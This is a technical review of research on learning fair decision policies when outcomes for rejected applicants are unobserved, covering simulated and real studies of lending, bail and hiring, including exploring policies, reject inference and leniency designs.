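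A logistic regression, by contrast, extrapolates to people unlike any in its data, so it may start accepting them, rightly or wrongly. Kilbertus and colleagues use American credit scores to model a hypothetical bank that has 80% white and 20% black applicants and breaks even at 70% repayment. The bank first lends to everyone above a cutoff score, then fits a logistic regression to the results and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. When the cutoff was 650 or higher, the new policy achieved demographic parity but was essentially useless to the bank, however much data it had. This is probably because nearly all high-scoring borrowers repay, so the model predicted repayment for almost everybody. With a lower cutoff, the new policy could be close to the most profitable one and have a smaller gap between the groups.

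### Policies that keep exploring

A lender could avoid the trap by deciding every application with a coin toss, but this would be expensive, and it would be unethical for a court to do the same. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the lender need only use an *exploring* policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. Given enough data from such a policy, a learner can use inverse propensity weighting to evaluate other policies and get arbitrarily close to the best one. The lender could also explore without randomness, by accepting every hundredth applicant whatever their features.

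Their *semi-logistic policy* randomises decisions only for applicants who look like poor risks. It adds up an applicant's weighted features to get a score s. It accepts everyone with a score of zero or more, and accepts the rest with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

| Score | Chance of acceptance | Weight of each accepted person in later training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 100% | 1 |
| −1 | 27% | 3.7 |
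| −3 | 4.7% | 21 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 149 |

In each round, the system applies the policy to a new batch of people and sees the outcomes of those it accepts. It then adjusts the feature weights to increase

utility − (λ/2) × (difference in acceptance rates between groups)²,

where λ sets the importance of demographic parity. The system therefore learns which decisions pay off, without first trying to predict outcomes as accurately as possible.

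The researchers first tested this on simulated people with one feature and two equally large groups. They compared the exploring policies with a lender that repeatedly fitted a logistic regression to its accepted cases and applied a fixed cut-off. No method used group membership to make decisions. In one setting, the chance of success rose steadily with the feature, but not in the shape that a logistic regression assumes. The lender got stuck at the wrong cut-off and had a larger gap in acceptance rates between the groups than the best possible policy. The exploring policies found the right cut-off, and their gaps were similar to the best policy's or smaller.

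In the other setting, applicants in two separate ranges of the feature were worth accepting. The lender with the fixed cut-off found only one of them. The exploring policies had higher utility but also a larger gap between the groups. Better information about rejected people can therefore make decisions less equal, depending on who turns out to be worth accepting.

The last test used the COMPAS data on defendants in Florida, with release on parole as the decision and rearrest within two years as the outcome. The fixed cut-off did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After 100 of the 200 rounds, they were ahead even on total utility since the start, which includes losses from exploring. They also had consistently smaller gaps in release rates between white and other defendants, even without a fairness penalty. A large enough penalty closed the gap but lowered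 utility.

These results show that a system learning from its own decisions can sometimes become both more useful and fairer. But it does so by exploring, and its utility still counts every refusal as zero. The comparison also varies both exploration and the training objective, because the exploring policies train on utility while the fixed cut-off relies on a model trained to predict. Fitting the same predictive model to data from an exploring policy would have separated the two effects. Kilbertus and colleagues treat the COMPAS records as complete, although they acknowledge that the records probably have selective labels too.

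### Learning from the applications of declined people

A lender still has the applications of people it declines. *Don't Throw it Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) uses these applications to learn a summary of people's features that is less biased between groups, then trains a decision policy on that summary.

Declined applications help because borrowers alone don't represent everyone who applies. Suppose a lender accepts only people who earn more than 40,000. Its male and female borrowers may have similar salaries, so a model trained only on them would detect little connection between salary and gender. The full set of applications might show that many more women than men earn less than 40,000, so a salary cut-off excludes women more often.

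The researchers compared their method, FairAll, with several others over 200 rounds of decisions on real datasets. In most comparisons, FairAll accumulated more utility and had a smaller gap in acceptance rates. It even accumulated more utility than a logistic policy trained without any fairness requirement. It also outperformed versions that made less use of the declined applications, which suggests that using these applications produced part of the gain.

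This is evidence that information about declined people can improve both performance and fairness, but the information is their features, not their unrealised outcomes. Features are enough to measure demographic parity, but a lender that wanted equality of opportunity would still need to know which declined applicants would have repaid. The cost of accepting someone was also only 0.5 on most of the datasets, as it would be for a lender that breaks even when half of its borrowers repay. Exploration would be more expensive for a lender that needs 80% of its borrowers to repay.

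In *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) study how to collect the missing outcomes. In each round, their method relies on its current estimates for some kinds of applicant and explores others, then adds the new outcomes to its records. They prove that, with high probability, the method collects enough outcomes for every sufficiently common kind of applicant for which it relies on its estimates. The number required is proportional to 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, where ε sets the precision. Halving ε therefore requires about four times as many accepted applicants.

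"Sufficiently common" means at least ε/k of the population, where k is the number of kinds. With ε = 0.1 and 50 kinds, the guarantee excludes any kind that makes up less than 0.2% of applicants. Together, the excluded kinds make up less than 10% of applicants, which limits their effect on the lender's overall results. But a small minority could consist entirely of excluded kinds, so a guarantee about the whole population may offer its members little protection.

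### When decisions change later applicants

In the experiments described so far, a lender's decisions change what it knows but not who applies. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops this restriction. In its lending simulation, each person has a credit score from 1 to 10. Repaying a loan raises the score by one, defaulting lowers it by one, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. People with higher scores are more likely to repay, so a loan affects how likely the borrower is to repay the next one.

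Selective labels make it hard to train a fair policy in this setting. As in the earlier example of a lender auditing itself, the gap in equality of opportunity is always zero when measured only among accepted people, so penalising it has no effect on training. Some other measures are not always zero but can still be misleading. For example, *qualification parity* requires the groups to have equal repayment rates in the whole population. A lender can appear to achieve it by choosing borrowers with similar repayment rates from each group, even if the groups' overall rates still differ.

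The obvious remedy is to use a model's predictions in place of the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how errors in these predictions distort the measured gap. For each group, let r be the share of applicants the lender declines. Let e be the predicted repayment rate among those applicants minus the true one, and let q be the share of the whole group that the lender counts as repayers after filling in the predictions. The measured acceptance rate among repayers is then

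true acceptance rate × (1 − re/q).

In the earlier example of 200 applicants, the lender accepted 90% of the majority applicants who would repay and 60% of the minority applicants who would. It declined 50 minority applicants, 30 of whom would have repaid. The table shows how the measured gap changes with the number of those 50 the model predicts would repay, assuming its predictions for the majority are right.

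| Declined minority applicants predicted to repay | Measured acceptance rate of minority repayers | Measured gap, minority minus majority |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (correct) | 60% | −30 points |
| 10 | 82% | −8 points |
| 5 | 90% | 0 points |
| 0 | 100% | +10 points |

The lower the model's predicted repayment rates for declined minority applicants, the fairer the lender appears. A system that trains a policy and a predictive model together could therefore reduce its measured unfairness without treating anyone better.

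For *accuracy parity*, which requires equally accurate decisions in each group, the measured gap is the true gap minus the difference between the groups in re. Keeping both the measured gap and this difference within 2.5 points guarantees a true gap of at most 5 points. The limits for equality of opportunity are stricter. The lender can meet them by making better predictions or by declining fewer people from groups whose outcomes it predicts badly.

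The lender cannot observe prediction errors among declined applicants, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate those errors from people it accepted in earlier rounds. They give more weight to people who resemble the applicants it now declines, and use data from all previous policies to keep the weights from becoming too large. For example, if each of 20 policies gave someone a 5% chance of acceptance, that person would have a 64% chance of being accepted by at least one.

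The SELLF algorithm builds on *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. SELLF adds one penalty when the gap measured with predicted outcomes is too large, and another when declined applicants look very different from the people the lender has accepted. The second penalty encourages the policy to accept people whose outcomes are hard to predict. In a test that varied the weight of this penalty, a weight of 0.1 gave the smallest true gap in accuracy. A weight of 0.2 gave the largest, because the policy accepted too many people.

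The researchers tested SELLF on the lending simulation and two others. One, based on COMPAS, simulated bail decisions in which reoffending added to a defendant's record. The other, based on a Brazilian school exam, simulated admission to a preparatory course that raised students' chances of passing. The comparisons included PPO and three methods that were designed to satisfy constraints and measured fairness only among accepted people. A version of one of these three, POCAR, had access to everyone's true outcome.

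The table gives the true gap between groups, followed by the reward. Rewards exclude each system's starting balance of 1,000.

| Method | Lending, equality of opportunity | Bail, accuracy parity | School, qualification parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38; 625 | 0.09; −1 | 0.15; 220 |
| POCAR | 0.37; 627 | 0.06; −161 | 0.14; 203 |
| ELBERT | 0.30; 630 | 0.12; −242 | 0.18; 211 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41; 627 | 0.13; 0 | 0.18; 162 |
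| POCAR with all outcomes | 0.05; 157 | 0.08; −80 | 0.12; 69 |
| SELLF | 0.03; 246 | 0.05; −9 | 0.12; 132 |
| SELLF, never accepting the least likely | 0.05; 326 | 0.02; −44 | 0.14; 158 |

In lending, the three constrained methods behaved much like PPO, as expected from the theory when the fairness penalty is always zero. SELLF almost closed the gap. (The paper's text gives its gap as 0.05, not 0.03.) It also earned more than the version of POCAR that had access to every outcome, which Valdrighi and colleagues attribute to SELLF's higher acceptance rate. But the two systems use different algorithms, so this doesn't show that missing outcomes are an advantage. Running SELLF with all the outcomes would have better tested what it loses without them.

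Compared with PPO, SELLF was fairer but earned less in all three simulations, including about 60% less in lending. In the bail simulation, no method finished with more than it started with, and FOCOPS's reward of exactly zero suggests that it jailed everyone. In the school simulation, no method reached the target gap of 0.05. SELLF therefore shows that a system can become much fairer without seeing every outcome, but not that it can do so without losing reward.

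The policy in the last row of the table rejects everyone with less than a 25% chance of acceptance. This breaks the overlap assumption behind the theory, but the policy still met the fairness target in lending and bail. For all of SELLF's results, the researchers tuned each method to find the settings with the highest reward that met the fairness target, but the paper does not specify whether they used the true gap to do this. If they did, a real lender could not tune the system in the same way.

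### Retraining without random acceptance

SELLF relies on some randomness, but many organisations use fixed cut-offs. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study a lender that uses a fixed cut-off, repeatedly retrains its model, and whose decisions change its population of applicants. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that affect the population they make predictions about. A model is *stable* if it is the best one for the population it produces, so the lender has no reason to retrain it. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model when everyone's outcome is available and the population does not react too strongly.

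With selective labels, retraining may not find the best rule, even if the population never reacts. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay, but 90% have a feature value of −1 and 10% have a value of 1. The lender multiplies this value by a weight between zero and some maximum, and accepts anyone whose result is at least zero. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the weight that minimises its training loss would be zero, and it would accept everybody. But if it starts with any positive weight, it accepts only the 10%. They all repay, so retraining raises the weight to its maximum, which makes the lender as confident as possible in a rule that rejects the other 90%, who would also repay.

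Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious way to retrain. The lender uses real outcomes for borrowers. For each declined applicant, it calculates a range for the probability of repayment and trains the model to minimise an upper limit on the loss across that range. The range depends on how quickly the lender assumes this probability can change with the applicant's features. For example, suppose the probability changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of distance. If half of similar borrowers one unit away repay, the declined applicant's chance is between 35% and 65%. Rambachan and colleagues similarly limit how far declined applicants can differ from accepted ones.

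They tested this in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. After each round, credit scores rose for likely repayers and fell for likely defaulters, by amounts that depended on the model's predictions. Training also penalised differences in average predicted scores between black and white applicants. By the end, the average range for a declined applicant was only 16% to 24%. Cautious retraining came close to the results of a lender that saw every outcome, and ended closer to that lender's stable model than any other method tested, including training only on accepted applicants. A doubly robust method diverged, probably because it needs every applicant to have some chance of acceptance.

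The results did not depend heavily on the exact limit assumed, as the average prediction loss stayed at 0.336 when the limit was 50% too high or too low. But in the main tests the researchers gave the method the true limit, which a lender with a fixed cut-off could not learn from its borrowers alone. In another experiment, they estimated the limit by accepting a small number of applicants at random. A lender may therefore not need to explore continually, but it still needs some evidence from people it would normally decline.

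### When counting missed repayers rewards harm

Some losses from unfair decisions may appear only after the decisions have changed people's prospects. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares two measures of a lender's losses. The *selective cost* counts only the loans the lender makes. The *accuracy cost* counts defaults and declined applicants who would have repaid, so it includes unrealised gains.

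The paper first gives a reason why fairness might be profitable. Take a borrower with exactly an 80% chance of repaying, on whom the usual lender breaks even. Suppose that if the borrower repays, their chance of repaying another loan rises to 85%, and the lender expects to earn 25 on it. If the borrower defaults, the lender can decline them next time and lose nothing more. The first loan therefore adds 0.8 × 25 = 20 to the lender's expected profit in the next round.

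A lender that gives some weight to fairness accepts more of these borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight would have done better with a fairer policy. After the population has changed, the fairer policy is at least as good on both losses and fairness, and better on one. The result is strongest for *Rawlsian* fairness, which tries to help the worse-off group and never lowers either group's acceptance rate. *Egalitarian* fairness tries to close the gap between the groups, and may do so partly by declining more people from the better-off group. It therefore benefits the lender only if the lender gains more from one group than it loses on the other.

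The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants using credit-score data in which 88% of people were white and 12% were black. A default lowered a person's score by 150 points and a refusal by 50, while repayment raised it by 37.5, 75 or 150 points, depending on the simulation. With the selective cost and Rawlsian fairness, giving fairness too little weight left at least one side worse off than under a fairer policy, and neither side better off. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weight needed to avoid this was about 0.09, 0.19 or 0.27 respectively. At these weights, the cut-off for black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 or 550, while the cut-off for white applicants did not change. Egalitarian fairness was less successful. With a 75-point gain, the lender's later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight, because losses on white applicants outweighed the gains on black applicants.

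These comparisons start after the first round of loans has changed people's scores, so they leave out what the lender lost on that round. The lender loses very little on applicants just below break-even, but could lose a lot when the cut-off falls by 100 points. A lender would need to add up both rounds before concluding that the fairer policy was more profitable.

The accuracy cost has a more serious problem. With a gain of g and a loss of l, it equals

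selective cost + g × (number of applicants who would repay).

If decisions cannot change who would repay, the last term is fixed, so both costs lead to the same policy, as with two-sided and realised profit. But if decisions can change who would repay, the lender can reduce its accuracy cost by making fewer people able to repay.

Suppose repayment leaves a person's prospects unchanged, and default lowers their chance of repaying from 50% to 20%. If a lender declines people with a 50% chance in one round and again in the next, its second decision is wrong half of the time. If it lends to them in the first round, half default, and declining those people in the next round is wrong only 20% of the time. The error for those who repaid is still 50%, so the average error in the next round is 35% instead of 50%. The error falls even though nobody has become more creditworthy and half of the borrowers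 are worse off.

Valdrighi and colleagues found this effect in a simulation where scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the weight on fairness increased, the lender accepted more black applicants and their average chance of repaying fell. The accuracy cost improved and acceptance rates became fairer by the chosen measure, but the selective cost never improved. An evaluation that counted rejected applicants who would have repaid could therefore show better performance and greater fairness while the disadvantaged group became less creditworthy.

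Two-sided profit has the same flaw, since it counts avoided defaults as gains as well as counting missed repayers as losses. The flaw could not appear in Lee and colleagues' simulation because their applicants never change. Where lending affects people's prospects, a lender should not use either score without also measuring what happens to the applicants.

### Replaying the decision not taken

A researcher training a simulated robot can save its exact position, try one action, then return to that position and try another. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, use this ability to learn directly from the results of actions not taken. From each starting position, their method simulates every possible first action once, with the same random events and the same later actions each time. It then trains a neural network to predict each action's result minus the average result.

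Anything that affects every simulation equally cancels out when their results are compared. Suppose random events unrelated to the action add a variance of 100 to each result, while the difference between two actions' effects has a variance of 1. The difference between the two simulations' results has a variance of 201 if they use separate random events, but only 1 if they share the same events. For a lender, sharing events would be like seeing the same applicant go through the same recession with and without a loan.

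Chen and colleagues tested the method on four simulated physical systems, to which they added a lot of irrelevant random variation. The models had to choose the best of three or five actions for goals they had not seen in training. They compared the method with one model that predicted the future step by step and another that estimated the value of each action directly.

| System | Random choice | Differences between actions | Direct estimate of value | Prediction of the future |
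|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 33% | 99.98% | 99% | 25% |
| Reacher | 20% | 96% | 85% | 26% |
| Cheetah | 20% | 64% | 61% | 27% |
| Walker | 20% | 31% | 27% | 30% |

On the first three systems, the method did far better than predicting the future, but often only slightly better than estimating value directly. On Walker, the most complex system, every method did poorly. The added random variation also favoured the method, which was designed to cancel it. The goals were random combinations of measurements taken over 12 steps, so the results do not show that the method can make a robot walk. The experiments involved no people or groups and did not measure fairness.

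Earlier researchers tried to separate an action's effect from outside factors, such as luck, without replaying the action. Chen and colleagues cite *Counterfactual Credit Assignment*, a 2021 method by Mesnard and colleagues that does this using information about what happened later. Such methods can learn from ordinary experience, but they have to estimate what a replay would show directly.

Lenders and courts cannot replay a decision to see what the opposite choice would have led to. A lender could build a simulator from its loan records, but those records contain no outcomes for declined applicants, so the lender would have to estimate them from the outcomes of accepted applicants. Chen and colleagues warn that errors in a learned simulator may carry over into what the system learns from it. If loan officers had declined people for reasons missing from the records, every replay would repeat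 the resulting error in those estimates.

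## Evidence from real bail, hiring and lending decisions

The lenders and courts in the last section were simulated, so researchers could check what would have happened to the people who were rejected. Real records lack those outcomes, but researchers can estimate some of them when similar people happened to get different decisions, for example because one official was more lenient than another.

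### Finding similar people who got different decisions

Many organisations assign cases to staff more or less at random. Suppose two loan officers each get 1,000 applicants this way.

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 600 | 700 | 100 |
| Loans repaid | 540 | 610 | 70 |
| Share repaid | 90% | 87% | 70% |

The two sets of applicants are alike on average, so the last column describes the *marginal* applicants, who get a loan only if they see the lenient officer. If a repaid loan earns 100 and a default loses 400, the lender loses 5,000 on these 100 loans, even though the lenient officer's loans are profitable overall. The comparison gives no information about the 300 applicants whom both officers would decline.

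This *leniency design* assumes that assignment is as good as random, that the officer affects the outcome only through the decision, and that the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would. The last assumption, called *monotonicity*, is easy to violate. If the lenient officer declined 20 customers who would have repaid and whom the strict officer would have accepted, then the lenient officer added 120 people rather than 100, and 75% of them repaid rather than 70%.

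Researchers can also use a lenient officer's loans to test an algorithm without guessing any outcomes. They start with the lenient officer's 700 borrowers, all of whom have repayment records, and let the algorithm reject 100 of them. If 60 of those 100 had defaulted, the algorithm's remaining 600 loans would include 30 defaults, compared with the strict officer's 60. The test cannot evaluate a rule that accepts people the lenient officer declines.

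A fixed cut-off allows another comparison. If a lender accepts everyone who scores at least 600, people who score 599 would probably repay about as often as people who score 600. The lender can use this to decide whether to lower the cut-off slightly, but not to predict what would happen at 500. Accepting some applicants at random avoids this limit, because those borrowers represent everyone eligible, including people every loan officer would decline.

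### Bail decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, using data on defendants whom judges had released. They then started with the defendants released by the most lenient judges and let the algorithm choose whom else to detain. It did better than the stricter judges.

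They then simulated using the algorithm for all defendants. With the same share of defendants in jail, failures to appear would fall by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the court could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. These figures depend on the assumption that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The leniency test supports the algorithm's ranking without this assumption, but only among people whom lenient judges released.

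The study measured fairness by the racial make-up of the people in jail. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 89% of the people judges detained and 90% of those the unconstrained algorithm would detain. When the researchers required equal release rates for every racial group, failures to appear still fell by about 23%. The court could therefore have reduced both failures to appear and racial disparities, but the reduction in disparities came from the constraint. The study did not compare release rates among people who would have appeared, which is the comparison that equality of opportunity requires.

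The algorithm learned only from realised outcomes, and its advantage came from predicting better than judges. The researchers needed unrealised outcomes only to evaluate it. They assumed that the court would follow its recommendations, but real judges can override an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override a bail algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. A court that adopted an algorithm might therefore get much less than the simulated benefit.

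### Hiring with a bonus for uncertainty

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) is the study closest to the claim about learning from people an organisation usually rejects. It used 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants without an interview, and about 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire. The researchers measured quality by *hiring yield*, the share of interviewed applicants who received and accepted an offer.

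They compared the recruiters with two algorithms. The first was an ordinary supervised model, which learned from past interviews and chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second added a bonus for uncertainty, giving each applicant the score

p̂ + 1.96√((x − x̄)ᵀV⁻¹(x − x̄)),

where p̂ is the predicted chance, x is the applicant's features, x̄ is their average and V measures how much the features vary in the training data. The bonus is largest for people unlike those the company has interviewed before.

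Suppose 5% of 1,000 past interviewees studied theatre, and the bonus depends only on this feature. A theatre graduate would get a bonus of about 27 percentage points, and everyone else about 1 point, so a theatre graduate with a 10% predicted chance would rank above a non-theatre applicant with a 15% chance. With 100,000 past interviewees in the same proportions, the theatre graduate's bonus would be less than 3 points, and the other applicant would rank higher.

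Both algorithms began with data from 2016 and 2017, then chose from the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. They selected as many applicants as the recruiters had. The table also includes two variants, one that could not use race, ethnicity or gender and one with a quota based on each group's share of applicants.

| Selection rule | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Estimated hiring yield |
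|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |
| Uncertainty bonus without race, ethnicity or gender | 14% | Slightly below 27% |
| Supervised model with quota | 19% | About 10% |

The bonus rule did better than the recruiters on both measures. It chose far more Black and Hispanic applicants than the supervised model did, but its estimated yield was slightly lower. The quota reduced yield, probably because it required a roughly constant number of minority interviews in each batch of 100 applicants, however strong the candidates were. The bonus rule could vary the number from batch to batch.

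The fairness measure is the share of interviews that each group received, which can be calculated without the missing outcomes. Calculating the hiring yields requires estimates of those outcomes, because the company never used the algorithms and many of the applicants the algorithms chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues made these estimates by inverse propensity weighting, assuming that interviewed and rejected applicants with the same recorded features were equally likely to be hired if interviewed. This assumption is more plausible here than in many settings, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little information that was missing from the data.

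The researchers tested the assumption using the random assignment of applications to recruiters. If recruiters could spot talent that the data did not record, the few people chosen by strict recruiters should have had a higher hiring rate than the many chosen by lenient ones, but they did not. A comparison that requires no weighting also favoured the algorithm. The researchers ranked everyone who got an interview by the bonus rule and by a model of the recruiters' preferences. The company hired 17% of those in the top half only under the bonus rule, compared with 6% of those in the top half only under the recruiter model.

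They also used the leniency design to examine marginal applicants, those who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter saw their application.

| Marginal applicants | Low bonus-rule score | High bonus-rule score | Low supervised score | High supervised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 6.3% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| Black or Hispanic | 6.9% | 9.8% | 13.9% | 4.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that following the bonus rule for these applicants would increase both hiring yield and diversity. The estimates are in that direction, but their standard errors are 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points. Only the lower share of Black and Hispanic people among those with high supervised scores is clearly more than chance. The strongest evidence that the bonus rule improves both measures is therefore the weighted comparison, which assumes selection on observables.

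During the 16 months, the bonus mostly worked as a different way of ranking people, which favoured unusual applicants and lowered yield only slightly. The bonus is meant to help later, when the company has discovered good candidates it would have missed. But the researchers saw no sign that either algorithm learned in this period, and the two had similar yields at the end, so the gain did not come from learning.

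To test whether learning could matter, the researchers altered the data so that Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until the company would have hired all of them. The bonus rule detected the improvement much sooner than the supervised model, which rarely selected Black applicants and so had few chances to detect it. In simulations where a minority group's quality fell, the bonus rule selected far fewer people from that group. Its effect on diversity therefore depends on how well the new candidates do.

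The study may also overstate how long that effect would last. There, an algorithm could learn only from people whom both it and the recruiters had chosen. If it selected 50 theatre graduates but recruiters had interviewed five of them, it would learn from only five outcomes. Its estimates would therefore stay uncertain for longer than in real use, and it would keep giving theatre graduates a larger bonus.

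Finally, being hired is a human judgment, so if interviewers underrated some group, an algorithm trained on their decisions would learn to do the same. Li and colleagues had performance ratings or promotion records for only about 200 employees. People whom the recruiter model favoured were less likely to get the top rating, while those with high bonus-rule scores were more likely to be promoted. This is mildly reassuring, but these employees are a small, highly selected group.

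### Profits on marginal loans

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) applied the leniency design to a British lender. The data covered 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 loan examiners between 2012 and 2014. The average loan was about £290, at an annual rate of 663%, and 35% of first loans ended in default. Branches used a rotation system that in effect assigned applicants to examiners at random, although immigrants saw only examiners of the same background. An applicant who saw the most lenient examiner was 36 percentage points more likely to take a loan than one who saw the strictest.

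The researchers looked for bias by comparing the profits on marginal loans, which are loans to applicants on the borderline of approval. An examiner who applied the same standard to everyone would stop lending to each group at the same expected profit. If marginal immigrants are more profitable than marginal native-born applicants, the examiner has held immigrants to a higher standard. Average profits can't show this, because one group may have a larger share of very profitable customers even when the standard is the same.

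| Group | Long-run profit on a marginal loan | Comparison group | Long-run profit on a marginal loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | £767 | Native-born | £197 |
| Older applicants | £688 | Younger applicants | £340 |
| Women | Not measurably different from men | Men | Not measurably different from women |

The lender was losing money by turning away more immigrants and older people than it should have. The estimates of these unrealised gains do not assume that declined applicants resemble accepted ones with the same records. They rely instead on random assignment, monotonicity, and examiners affecting profits only by deciding whether to lend. That last condition is reasonable here, because examiners could not set the interest rate or the size of the loan, and the law forbade them to advise applicants.

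The examiners' incentives, and not just poor prediction, help explain their decisions. Their bonuses rose with the number of loans they made and fell with defaults in the first few months, but most of the lender's profit depended on whether customers kept borrowing over the next year or two. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other customers who were equally profitable in the long run, perhaps because they had less cash to cover an unexpected bill. When Dobbie and colleagues repeated the test with early defaults instead of long-run profits, they found no significant differences between groups.

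The choice of outcome therefore mattered as much as the missing data. A lender could have recovered every declined applicant's unrealised outcome perfectly and still had the same bias if it defined that outcome as early default.

The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict long-run profits. Compared with the most lenient fifth of examiners, the next fifth rejected 8.5 percentage points more applicants and earned the lender £29 less per applicant. If the algorithm had instead chosen the extra rejections from among the lenient examiners' customers, the lender would have earned £38 more per applicant. The gain would still have been £33 if the algorithm had not used nationality, age or gender. At each level of predicted profit, actual profits did not differ by nationality, age or gender, so the researchers found no sign that the algorithm was biased.

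They also estimate that using the algorithm for all applicants would raise profits by £55 per applicant, or 21%. This figure is less reliable because it assumes that selection depended only on recorded features and that the algorithm predicts profits perfectly. If some predictions are wrong, an algorithm that picks the people with the highest predictions will look better than it is when scored on those same predictions. As in the bail and hiring studies, nobody used the algorithm to make decisions.

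A fairer lending rule was not necessarily better for the borrowers. About 45% of marginal borrowers defaulted on their first loan, and the most profitable customers were often those who borrowed repeatedly at very high rates. Dobbie and colleagues say the effects of such credit on people's welfare are largely unknown, and they do not estimate whether more of it would have made immigrants better off.

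### Filling in outcomes for declined borrowers

Banks have long used *reject inference* to try to deal with missing repayment records. It assigns estimated outcomes to declined applicants so that a credit-scoring model can learn from them too. In one form, *self-learning*, the lender trains a model on past borrowers, uses it to label some declined applicants as likely repayers or defaulters, adds them to the data and trains the model again. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) used different training procedures for the labelling model and the final scoring model, and reported better results on real credit data than with ordinary self-learning.

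Large gains seem unlikely, because the labels come from the model's existing predictions about borrowers. If the model wrongly predicts that people with short credit histories will default, labelling more of them will only reinforce the mistake.

Checking these methods properly requires data on borrowers whom the lender accepted without screening. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used such a sample in *Fighting Sampling Bias* to test a version of self-learning designed to account for the bias in the data. They conclude that reject inference has "modest potential" to improve credit scores, and that correcting how lenders evaluate their models is much more promising. Their Bayesian evaluation method treats the missing outcomes as uncertain and estimates how well a model will perform on future applicants.

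An example shows why evaluation might matter more. Suppose a lender accepts 30% of applicants and is choosing between two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about accepted applicants | 88% | 85% |
| Correct about declined applicants | 60% | 75% |
| Correct about all applicants | 68% | 78% |

A lender that tests the models only on its borrowers will choose A, although B is much better for the people who will apply. Better evaluation could correct this choice without making either model more accurate. It requires only a good estimate of each model's overall performance, whereas reject inference has to assign an outcome to each declined applicant it adds.

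Kozodoi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from real lending on whether filling in unrealised outcomes helps to train a model, and their results suggest that the benefit is small. They studied accuracy and profit, not fairness between groups. Chang and Wiens had more success with medical data, but some of the models they compared their method with counted every untested patient as healthy. A bank that already leaves declined applicants out of its training data has less to gain.

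### Who pays for exploration

A sample of unscreened borrowers is valuable because it is expensive to collect. Suppose a lender accepts 1,000 people at random and 60% repay. If the lender gains 100 on each repaid loan and loses 400 on each default, it loses 100,000 overall. It learns the overall repayment rate to within about 3 percentage points, but if only 100 of the borrowers belong to a minority group, it learns that group's rate only to within about 10 points. To learn the minority group's rate to within 3 points, the lender would need to make about 10,000 random loans, at a cost of a million.

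The lender could save money by including more minority applicants in the experiment. But that would mean choosing people by group, and more of the defaults would then be in the group the experiment is supposed to help. Of 1,000 minority borrowers in this example, 600 would repay their loans and 400 would have a default on their record.

Exploration risks much less in hiring than in lending, where one default can cancel the profit from several good loans. An unsuccessful interview takes some staff time and an afternoon of the applicant's, and most interviews at the company that Li and colleagues studied were already unsuccessful. The success of an uncertainty bonus in hiring is therefore weak evidence that a similar bonus would be profitable in lending. Even in hiring, if the number of interviews is fixed, each one given to an applicant with uncertain prospects is one that somebody else would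 have had.

A court that released more defendants to learn how they behave would put potential victims, who have no part in the bail decision, at risk. Detaining people at random would be worse, because it would deprive them of their freedom without showing how they would have behaved if released. The bail and lending studies avoided such experiments by using existing differences in leniency between officials. This method does no extra harm, but it provides no information about people whom every official rejects.

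Exploration may also take too long to make up for its early losses. Lee and colleagues point out that in Kilbertus and colleagues' experiments, the exploring policies did not overtake the fixed one until about round 50. If each round lasted three months, that would take more than 12 years. A large lender could update its model more often, but an organisation that makes few decisions might never gain enough from exploring to offset those losses.

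### Legal limits on exploration

Lee and colleagues argue that a system that learns by exploring can raise more legal problems than an ordinary supervised model. Its random decisions can treat two people with identical applications differently. In European non-discrimination law, whether someone has been treated unlawfully can depend on a comparison with a similar person who was treated better, and a random decision could provide that comparison. A policy may also be fairer to a group in the long run but still discriminate against an individual while it is learning, and the organisation could be liable for that decision even if later applicants benefit.

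The design of the system affects how serious these problems are. Lee and colleagues give the example of a lender that randomly refuses someone its model expects to repay. A lender doesn't need to do this to learn about repayment, because refusing someone doesn't show whether they would have repaid. It can approve the applicants it expects to repay and randomise only among those it would otherwise decline, as the semi-logistic policy of Kilbertus and colleagues does. If the lender's budget is fixed, though, each loan to someone it would otherwise decline may still mean refusing a safer applicant.

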